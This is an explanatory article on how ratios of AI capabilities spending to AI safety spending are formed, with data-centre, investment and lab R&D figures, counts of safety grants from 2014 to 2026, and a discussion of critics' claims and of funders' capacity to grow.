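# Spending on AI risk reduction compared with spending on AI capabilities

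## What is being compared, and how a ratio is formed

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), safety spending is money for work meant to reduce the risk that AI systems cause a catastrophe, and capabilities spending is money for making those systems able to do more. Capabilities spending is much larger, and for about a decade researchers, funders and campaigners have tried to estimate how much larger. They usually give the answer as a funding ratio, which is capabilities spending divided by safety spending over the same period. Their ratios differ by orders of magnitude, mostly because they count different things as safety or capabilities spending.

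A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. People who quote a ratio also tend to mention neglectedness and marginal value. Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. Marginal value is what one more dollar, researcher or unit of computing power would achieve, rather than the average achieved so far.

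### The two kinds of work, and who pays

Much safety work is technical research. Some researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). Others study the inner workings of trained models (interpretability) or design checks that work even when a model misbehaves (control). Evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Safety work also includes work on laws and standards, as well as courses and fellowships that bring new people into these jobs.

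Philanthropists pay for much of this through grants to non-profit groups and universities. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and governments run bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Capabilities work starts with research too. At frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), staff think of changes to a model's design or training and test them in small experiments. They also gather and generate data. When enough ideas have worked, they combine them in a final training run, which produces the model that the company releases. All of this requires compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models, which requires chips, buildings and electricity.

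Spending on AI capabilities is mostly private. Large technology companies build data centres with their own cash and, increasingly, borrowed money. Investors buy shares in the labs, and customers pay for the products. Governments contribute comparatively little, at least in the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts federal contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put fourteen times as much into American AI companies in 2025 alone. The public and private shares are harder to determine in China, because state-backed investment funds there had put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms by 2023, and counts of private investment leave that money out.

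### Three choices behind every ratio

The ratio depends on what counts as safety spending. A strict analyst might count only grants to outside organisations whose stated aim is to prevent a catastrophe. A broader count adds the companies' safety teams, the government institutes and perhaps the cost of keeping model weights secure, though a company would pay for some of that security anyway to protect its property. An even broader count includes work on bias, privacy and offensive content. Some research also belongs on both sides of the ratio. The standard example is training models on human feedback, which made them better behaved and much easier to sell.

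Small errors in separating safety spending from capabilities spending can change the ratio a lot. Suppose a lab has a research budget of $20 billion, including $0.5 billion for safety, and outside groups spend another $0.5 billion on safety. Capabilities spending is then $19.5 billion and safety spending is $1 billion, so the ratio is 19.5. If an analyst cannot see how the lab divides its budget and counts all of it as capabilities spending, the ratio becomes 20 divided by 0.5, or 40. Misclassifying $0.5 billion roughly doubles the ratio, almost entirely because it halves the safety figure.

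The analyst also has to decide what counts as capabilities spending. The options range from all new data centres, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars, to only the experiments that one lab's researchers run, which cost single-digit billions.

The last choice is whether to count commitments or money spent in the year. A commitment is promised money, often covering several years. If a foundation awards a research group $30 million over three years, a count of commitments includes $30 million in the year of the award and nothing in the next two, while a count of spending includes roughly $10 million in each year. The difference can be enormous on the capabilities side. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion cloud contract with the software company Oracle that begins only in 2027, so the full amount counts as a 2025 commitment but none of it as 2025 spending. Anthropic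 had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments by the autumn of 2026, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported, while its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of the year had risen by $14.4 billion. A ratio of one side's commitments to the other side's spending therefore has no clear meaning.

### Four measures of capabilities spending

**Data-centre investment.** The broadest of the usual measures is the capital expenditure, or capex, of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Capex is spending on long-lasting assets, which for these companies now means mainly chips, servers, and the buildings and power supply around them. In February 2026, the four companies forecast a total of about $650 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026).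 By July, they had raised the total to between $720 billion and $745 billion, according to *Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B for 2026* (2026).

In the autumn, Microsoft cut its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, while Amazon's stayed at $220 billion and Alphabet's at $200 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. Adding Meta's figure of about $150 billion, from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, gives a total of about $740 billion. The Financial Times reached the same total, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

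Those are forecasts. By the end of September the four companies had spent $496.7 billion, against $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish market report. The companies' definitions also differ slightly, since Amazon quotes cash outlays while Microsoft and Meta include some leases, but an error of a few per cent hardly matters for a ratio. A more serious problem is that much of this money is only loosely connected to making AI more capable. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of it secures future capacity or keeps existing systems running. The research group Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Data centres also answer customers' requests, which is known as inference. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in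 October that inference brings in well over half of the AI revenue of the company's cloud business.

**Private investment.** For 2025, Stanford HAI put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $344.7 billion worldwide. These figures count money raised in financing events, such as venture capital and private equity rounds, by AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Money raised in a year can differ from money spent that year, because a start-up that closes a round in December may spend the proceeds over the next three years.

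The count includes all kinds of AI companies, with $11.8 billion for medicine and healthcare and $4.1 billion for retail, but excludes what Google or Meta spends on AI from its own revenue. The most relevant category, at $143.2 billion worldwide, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, so it could well include both a company that sells safety testing and one that trains frontier models. Including mergers, minority stakes and public offerings raises the worldwide total to $581.7 billion, about four times the $143.2 billion in the same chapter, so it matters which figure a source means by "AI investment" in 2025.

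**The labs' research and development.** A narrower measure is what frontier labs spend on developing new models, excluding the cost of serving customers. The best figure is for OpenAI and comes from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. That was 56% of its total costs of $34 billion. The rest went mainly on running models for users and on sales and marketing. Of the research and development money, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, most likely for the computing power to train models.

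The $19.18 billion covers only OpenAI, so it is better treated as a minimum. There is no good total for all the companies, since Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are part of much larger businesses. Scaling up from compute is unreliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers, and OpenAI had about 28% of their combined capacity at the end of 2025. If the other four spent in proportion, the group's research and development would come to about $67 billion. But the same rule would give Anthropic about $13 billion, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of everything Anthropic spent that year. Capacity grew so fast during 2025 that December's shares are a poor guide to the whole year.

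**Research without the final training runs.** The narrowest measure of capabilities spending leaves out the runs that produce released models and keeps the earlier exploration. Someone might prefer it because exploration is the closest counterpart to safety research, since both involve running experiments to find out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending at about $5 billion, of which final training runs took 9.6%, or roughly $0.5 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion went on experiments, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models. These figures exclude salaries.

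To see whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu turned to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to publish their research and development compute bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each final training run from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it took:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price of one chip for an hour

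The division gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying by the hourly price gives the cost in dollars. Denain and Wu assume a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the chips achieve a quarter of that peak and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 11.2 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Because the inputs are uncertain, Denain and Wu let the share of the peak range from 15% to 35% for most training and the price from $1.50 to $3.00. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million. They drew the inputs at random 50,000 times and looked at the spread of the results.

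Their central estimates put final training runs at 22.6% of research and development compute for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and excluding that model lowers it to about 12%. So the broad pattern holds at three companies of very different sizes, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

The four measures overlap, so adding them together would count some spending more than once. A single experiment can affect all four. For example, when an investor buys new OpenAI shares, the purchase counts as private investment. When OpenAI uses that cash to rent Microsoft's servers for an experiment, the rent counts as research and development, and Microsoft has already reported its purchase of those servers as capex.

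### How much of the money is compute

Compute is the largest expense at every AI company for which a breakdown exists. Epoch AI compiled three of these breakdowns in 2026, and the table shows its figures as shares of each company's total expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
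| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| All compute | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

The two Chinese columns come from the listing documents and are fairly solid. Epoch AI estimated the Anthropic column from press reports. The news site The Information reported that Anthropic expected a loss of $5.2 billion (before interest, tax and depreciation) on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. It also reported $4.1 billion for training models and a gross margin of 40%, which means the cost of serving customers was the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls the result somewhat speculative because the accounting rules behind second-hand reports are unclear.

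OpenAI looks similar on the audited figures. Its payments to Microsoft alone came to $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs.

A ratio in dollars is therefore largely a comparison of computing bills. A small policy institute spends almost nothing on computing. A lab that doubles its rented servers without hiring anyone greatly increases its capabilities spending, but a count of researchers would not show the increase.

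The split between research and serving customers also changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research in 2024. Whether serving customers counts as capabilities spending is debatable. It brings in revenue that pays for the next model, but answering a user's question does not make the system more capable.

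### One safety budget, four ratios

Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on safety. This is a round number to simplify the arithmetic, not an estimate. Dividing each of the four measures by $1 billion gives the following ratios.

| Capabilities spending | Amount | Year | Ratio to $1 billion of safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre investment by four technology companies | $740 billion | 2026, forecast | 740 to 1 |
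| Private investment in US AI companies | $285.9 billion | 2025 | 286 to 1 |
| OpenAI's research and development | $19.2 billion | 2025 | 19 to 1 |
| OpenAI's research compute without final training runs | $4.5 billion | 2024 | 4.5 to 1 |

The top ratio is about 164 times the bottom one, though both use the same safety budget. The biggest single step, a factor of fifteen, is between private investment and OpenAI's research and development. Part of that step is a real difference between kinds of spending, and part comes from narrowing the capabilities figure from a whole country's AI industry to one company while the safety figure still covers the world. Neither 19 nor 4.5 is therefore the world's ratio. They would be fair numbers if the $1 billion were OpenAI's own safety budget, and adding the other labs' spending would raise both.

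The figures also cover different years, and spending is growing fast enough for this to change the ratio substantially. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If, as before, half of that goes to research and development and final training runs take about a tenth of that half, the narrowest measure comes to between $22 billion and $23 billion for OpenAI alone. The ratio in the bottom row would then be about 22 instead of 4.5, with the definition unchanged. Comparing last year's safety grants with this year's data centre spending introduces the same error at the top of the table, where spending nearly doubled in twelve months.

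Changing the safety figure changes the ratios in all four rows by the same factor. If a stricter definition of safety cuts the $1 billion to $500 million, every ratio doubles. If the $1 billion turns out to be commitments that grantees will spend evenly over three years, the amount for the current year is $333 million and every ratio triples, which raises the top row to 2,220 to 1. Two careful analysts could therefore agree on every payment and still publish ratios as far apart as 4.5 to 1 and 2,220 to 1.

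## Counts of grants for AI safety, 2014 to 2026

Analysts have usually estimated AI safety spending from grants, because foundations tend to publish what they gave, to whom and when, whereas companies rarely disclose what their safety teams cost. An analyst can pick out the AI safety grants from the foundations' lists and add them up by year. The totals run from $1.75 million for 2014 to about $1.85 billion for 2026, though part of that thousandfold rise comes from changes in what people count.

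### Early counts and McAleese's overview

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) covers the earliest years. The centre, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible, added up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines. In 2014 nearly all such work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which together spent $1.75 million. Total spending was $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had a relevant programme. For the few that were companies, such as Google DeepMind, the centre estimated spending by multiplying a rough number of safety researchers by $300,000.

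The centre tried to count money in the year when people did the work. For example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, awarded a round of grants in 2015. The centre assumed the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because money takes months to get through a university's administration.

The centre forecast $10.5 million for 2017 and called its data for that year a very loose guess. Later writers usually give about $9 million, as the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours does in *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026). Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) attributes the $9 million to the centre's article. The article came out in February 2017, so both numbers are forecasts of spending.

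McAleese lists two more early estimates. 80,000 Hours used the grants database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. The two estimates are compatible, mostly because Ord's range is wide.

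McAleese's own count, last updated in January 2025, is more detailed. It uses the databases of Open Philanthropy and several smaller funds, and it includes research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, but not work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or jobs. The main totals also leave out company safety teams, for which McAleese made a separate, rougher estimate.

For 2023, McAleese found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4.3 million. McAleese estimated that last figure by assuming that two-thirds of the fund's $6.67 million in grants went to AI safety.

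McAleese estimated a total of $111.2 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied $63.6 million of this, SFF $13.2 million, a US National Science Foundation programme $10 million, and a round of OpenAI grants $9.9 million. Smaller funds supplied the rest. A reader of the overview had earlier projected $189 million for 2024. That projection included $50 million for AI companies and a British government taskforce, which are not in McAleese's table. It also assumed that FLI would give $30 million, but McAleese later estimated $5 million. These two differences explain $75 million of the $78 million gap, and the others nearly cancel out.

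### The 2026 bulletin, funder by funder

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a newer count that covers thirteen funders and was current on 1 November 2026. Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public, is one of the thirteen. The bulletin's rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
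|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a recruitment page, since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The funder's upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | Target in a job advert |
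| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Published results of the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | $9.15 million granted by November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | $10 million | Part of a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
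| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | $7.05 million donated by November |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Manifund's estimate |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its 2026 figure has the firmest support among the large rows. In September 2026, the head of its AI safety grantmaking wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations).

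The figures in the next two rows are much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, jobs, community programmes and what the foundation calls AI resilience. He did not say how much each would get. In June the head of the resilience programme, Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

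Only part of the $130 million is for AI safety. Zaremba's programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety clearly fits a strict definition. A broader definition could include much of the biological and cyber work, because AI may make such attacks easier, but including research on how AI affects children's learning would be hard to justify. Zaremba doesn't say how the money is split, but if the foundation divided it equally between the four areas, model safety would get about $33 million, far below the $250 million in the table.

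By November the foundation had still not published a list of these grants. Manifund also cites a report by the news site Inside Philanthropy that by late September the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. The count of zero for 2025 is easier to check. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports that the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025. Those grants had little to do with catastrophic risk.

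Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on their giving. In the summer of 2026 its row showed $350 million, which Manifund calculated by doubling half a year's growth in a running total on Longview's website. The row now shows $200 million, a target from a recruitment page that Longview has taken down. In a later job advert, also withdrawn, Longview said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

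The figures in two more rows could turn out too high. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its focus areas, which also include animal welfare and democracy. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from donors in several countries, had mobilised just over $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million by the end of the year.

The 2026 total of $1.85 billion relies partly on guesses about how much the OpenAI Foundation and Longview will give. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it has announced and Longview repeats its 2025 total, the sum falls to $1.59 billion. That difference of about $260 million is large in dollars but small compared with the differences that result from disagreements over what counts as capabilities spending.

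### How the counts go wrong

Foundations' grant lists record commitments, and McAleese attributes the swings in Open Philanthropy's totals to large multi-year grants. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The sums are now larger. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. A count of commitments puts all $138 million in 2026, but if the two groups spend the money evenly, they will use about $58 million in the first year.

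Some promised money never reaches AI safety work. McAleese estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, using money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. McAleese excludes those later grants but warns that the $32 million may still be an overestimate.

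Money that passes through several funders can appear in each one's total. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's income came from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese subtracted those grants from Open Philanthropy's total. Manifund does not make this correction. Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's website, so that money probably appears in both rows.

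Manifund thinks that such overlaps hardly affect the overall picture, and the figures support this. Five of the smaller funders mostly pass on money from other donors: Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they account for $108 million, or 6% of the expected total for 2026. Even if all of that money were also counted in other rows, subtracting it would leave a total above $1.7 billion. Longview is a bigger unknown because it mostly advises clients on which grants to make, and those clients may also give through other funds in the table.

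Adding recipients' announcements to funders' lists makes double counting a more serious problem. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, which all already have rows in Manifund's table.

Public lists of grants are also incomplete. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. As of November 2026, its public database did not contain that grant, the Redwood grant or a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, which together come to at least $240 million. The database was missing most of the year's money. It listed only $287 million under the two relevant funds for the whole of 2026, although Coefficient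 Giving had committed $352 million in August alone.

Even figures for past years change. The 2025 total for one Coefficient fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, which suggests that staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. McAleese found $19.86 million in SFF grants for 2024, but SFF's website now lists $41 million for that year.

The counts include some grants outside AI safety and omit some funding for it. McAleese judged that about two-thirds of SFF's 2024 grants went to AI safety, but Manifund counts all $35 million of SFF's 2025 grants. Applying McAleese's share would cut that to about $23 million. Manifund also leaves out FLI, several smaller funders and donations of computing power. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread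 evenly, that is $50 million a year, more than most of the funders in the table give. The counts also omit public funding, except for the American programme in McAleese's 2024 total.

### Reconciling the figures for Coefficient Giving

These problems explain why published totals for the largest funder differ so much. McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's giving at $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, a rise of 38%. The funder itself reports $168 million for 2024. Comparing that total with McAleese's 2023 figure makes its giving appear to have nearly quadrupled in a year, mostly because the two figures were counted differently.

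McAleese looked for AI safety grants in the public database, while the funder's own total includes security and fieldbuilding, and presumably grants not yet listed there. Open Philanthropy also had a separate programme for growing the effective altruism community, which may have made some of the training grants that now count as fieldbuilding. If the funder's own total also grew by 38%, it would have been about $121 million in 2023, but that is only a rough guess.

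The figures for 2025 are closer together. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund's $409 million combines two public lists, with $324.3 million from a fund called Navigating Transformative AI and $85 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks, some of whose grants may not concern AI. 80,000 Hours reports over $400 million, based on a figure Coefficient Giving shared privately. Policy work could account for much of the difference, since Coefficient Giving funds it but does not mention it in the description of the $351 million. The 17% gap between $351 million and $409 million is too small to change a funding ratio much.

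With the same adjustment, which uses the funder's own figures for both years, the whole field's total grew 2.4 times, from about $216 million in 2024 to about $508 million in 2025. Without it, the increase appears fivefold, from McAleese's $111.2 million to Manifund's $566 million. Growth is expected to be faster in 2026, when even the cautious total of $1.59 billion would be more than three times the adjusted figure for 2025.

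The table gathers the unadjusted totals. Because each source counts differently, the steps between sources say little about growth.

| Year | Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Organisations' budgets, in the year of the work |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same |
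| 2017 | $10.5 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same, forecast |
| 2019 | about $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Spending by effective altruists |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Ord | Spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2023 | about $80 million | McAleese | Three funds only |
| 2024 | $111.2 million | McAleese | Main grant programmes |
| 2025 | about $566 million | Manifund | Thirteen funders |
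| 2026 | about $1.85 billion | Manifund | Thirteen funders, expected |

### The critics' totals and the charge of manufactured concern

Some critics add up the same grants to argue that the field has too much money and influence. One is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology industry culture and has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Two summaries of public data had put the total at $500 million and $883 million. In a post preserved on a bookmark page, *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt objected that both left out $665 million belonging to FLI and raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

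The $665 million is a gift of cryptocurrency that FLI received in 2021. McAleese rightly leaves it out of the yearly totals. FLI's published grants for 2025 came to $7.08 million, about 1% of the gift, although FLI also spends money on its own work. Counting the gift as safety spending would treat an endowment as a budget, and adding FLI's later grants would count the same money twice.

Including forecasts with past grants can make a cumulative total much higher. Manifund's columns for 2025 and 2026 sum to $2.4 billion. Adding the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given up to 2023, by McAleese's count, and the $168 million it committed in 2024 brings the total to $2.9 billion. About $1.1 billion of that is from the years before 2026. Nearly two-thirds is money that funders expected to commit during 2026, some of it for work that will last until 2028 or 2029.

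Including other causes inflates the total even more. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, reported that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post piece excerpted on bubbles.town. Yet 80,000 Hours puts Coefficient Giving's donations to all causes at just over $6 billion by mid-2026 and says that more than half went to causes other than AI safety. Its best guess for all philanthropic spending on AI safety to date is under $5 billion. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so it is not neutral, but the yearly figures point to a much lower total still. McAleese's $336 million and Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $855 million.

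In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Weiss-Blatt likewise describes the field as a top-down movement with no grassroots.

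The poll is weak evidence for this. China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic history, and any of these could produce such a gap without any grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the existential risks that concern the donors. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, their own fears would probably be more prominent. Adelstein also argued that wealthy people's belief in a risk is no reason to dismiss it. He is right, but that doesn't settle how much their money affects what everyone else hears.

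The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that some safety groups now pay to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsors popular video makers. One paid collaboration on YouTube in 2025 drew 1.6 million views, about 200 times the combined views of all the videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026. But the newspaper describes this as a change of strategy after a decade in which donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on getting elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which produced staff for AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. That earlier spending fits the charge of top-down influence better than that of mass propaganda.

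Another reply is that safety grants are small compared with the industry's spending. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna points to the "hundreds of billions of dollars" going into making AI more capable. She and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, finance most of Coefficient Giving's grants. In 2025, private investors put about 505 times as much into American AI companies as Manifund's thirteen funders gave to safety, and OpenAI's research and development alone cost 34 times as much as those grants. For 2026, the four technology companies' planned data-centre investment is about 400 times the expected safety grants.

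Those ratios compare resources, but Sacks's complaint is about influence. Money spent on data centres does not persuade anyone, and a few million dollars spent on politics can have a large effect. It would be fairer to compare what the donors spend on advocacy with what the industry spends on lobbying, advertising and political campaigns. The grant totals do not show how much the donors spend on advocacy, because they also include research such as the $160 million alignment project at Resolution.

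## Coefficient Giving's expansion and the limits on spending more

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the safety grants that Manifund expects in 2026, so its growth is a practical test of the field's absorptive capacity, meaning how much money the field can use well in a year. That capacity depends on the field's people, its organisations and the grantmakers who find, judge and recommend projects to funders. If good projects run out long before the money does, a funding ratio of 400 to 1 is a poor reason to give more.

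### Bigger grants and faster approval

Coefficient Giving's safety commitments in August 2026 slightly exceeded its total for all of 2025. It is hurrying partly because the head of its AI safety work thinks AI could transform the world within a few years. It also expects a wave of donations from people whom AI has made rich. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it wants to help them grow before that money arrives.

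Much of the growth seems to come from larger grants. Of all the grants above $20 million that the funder has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks, more than half date from 2026. These risks include engineered pandemics as well as AI. One of the 2026 grants went to Resolution, an organization led by Geoffrey Irving that combines mathematical theory with experiments to make alignment research more rigorous. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the $160 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs.

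The grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total about $298 million, far more than Coefficient Giving committed to its whole safety portfolio in 2024. Epoch AI's grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four years, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity.

Decisions are also faster. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution waited six weeks for its much larger grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A grantmaker who moves fast may miss the reason other funders turned a project down, a problem that 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its guide to the profession. It is too early to know whether grant quality has fallen, because most of the new money has yet to produce any research.

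In September Coefficient Giving also began looking for people to start organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for teams that have a strong record. Coefficient Giving particularly hopes to attract staff from frontier labs.

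### The shortage of grantmakers and of projects

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main obstacle to doing more. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, Muehlhauser said, the money usually stays in an account for another year.

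*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell made the estimate in 20 minutes and has little confidence in it. If it is roughly right, and the number has not changed much since March, the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 comes to $31 million to $62 million per grantmaker, compared with $9 million to $19 million for the 2025 total.

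Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years before moving to the Astralis Foundation. He regularly saw his team reject or delay proposals that plausibly deserved money, mostly because nobody had time to examine them properly. Coefficient Giving also paused an open call for AI governance proposals, in part so that staff could look for projects themselves.

Hazell, Muehlhauser and 80,000 Hours were all encouraging people to become grantmakers when they made these claims, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. The paused call is better evidence, since a funder with staff to spare would have little reason to turn applicants away. But judging by the August total, staff time seems to limit the number of grants more than the number of dollars. A $160 million grant surely doesn't take 160 times as long to investigate as a $1 million grant. A funder with plenty of money but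 too few staff will therefore tend to make large grants to teams it already trusts, and is more likely to leave proposals for small projects by unknown people unread.

Hiring grantmakers would help less if there were few good projects to fund. In an online comment written before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back that work. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start.

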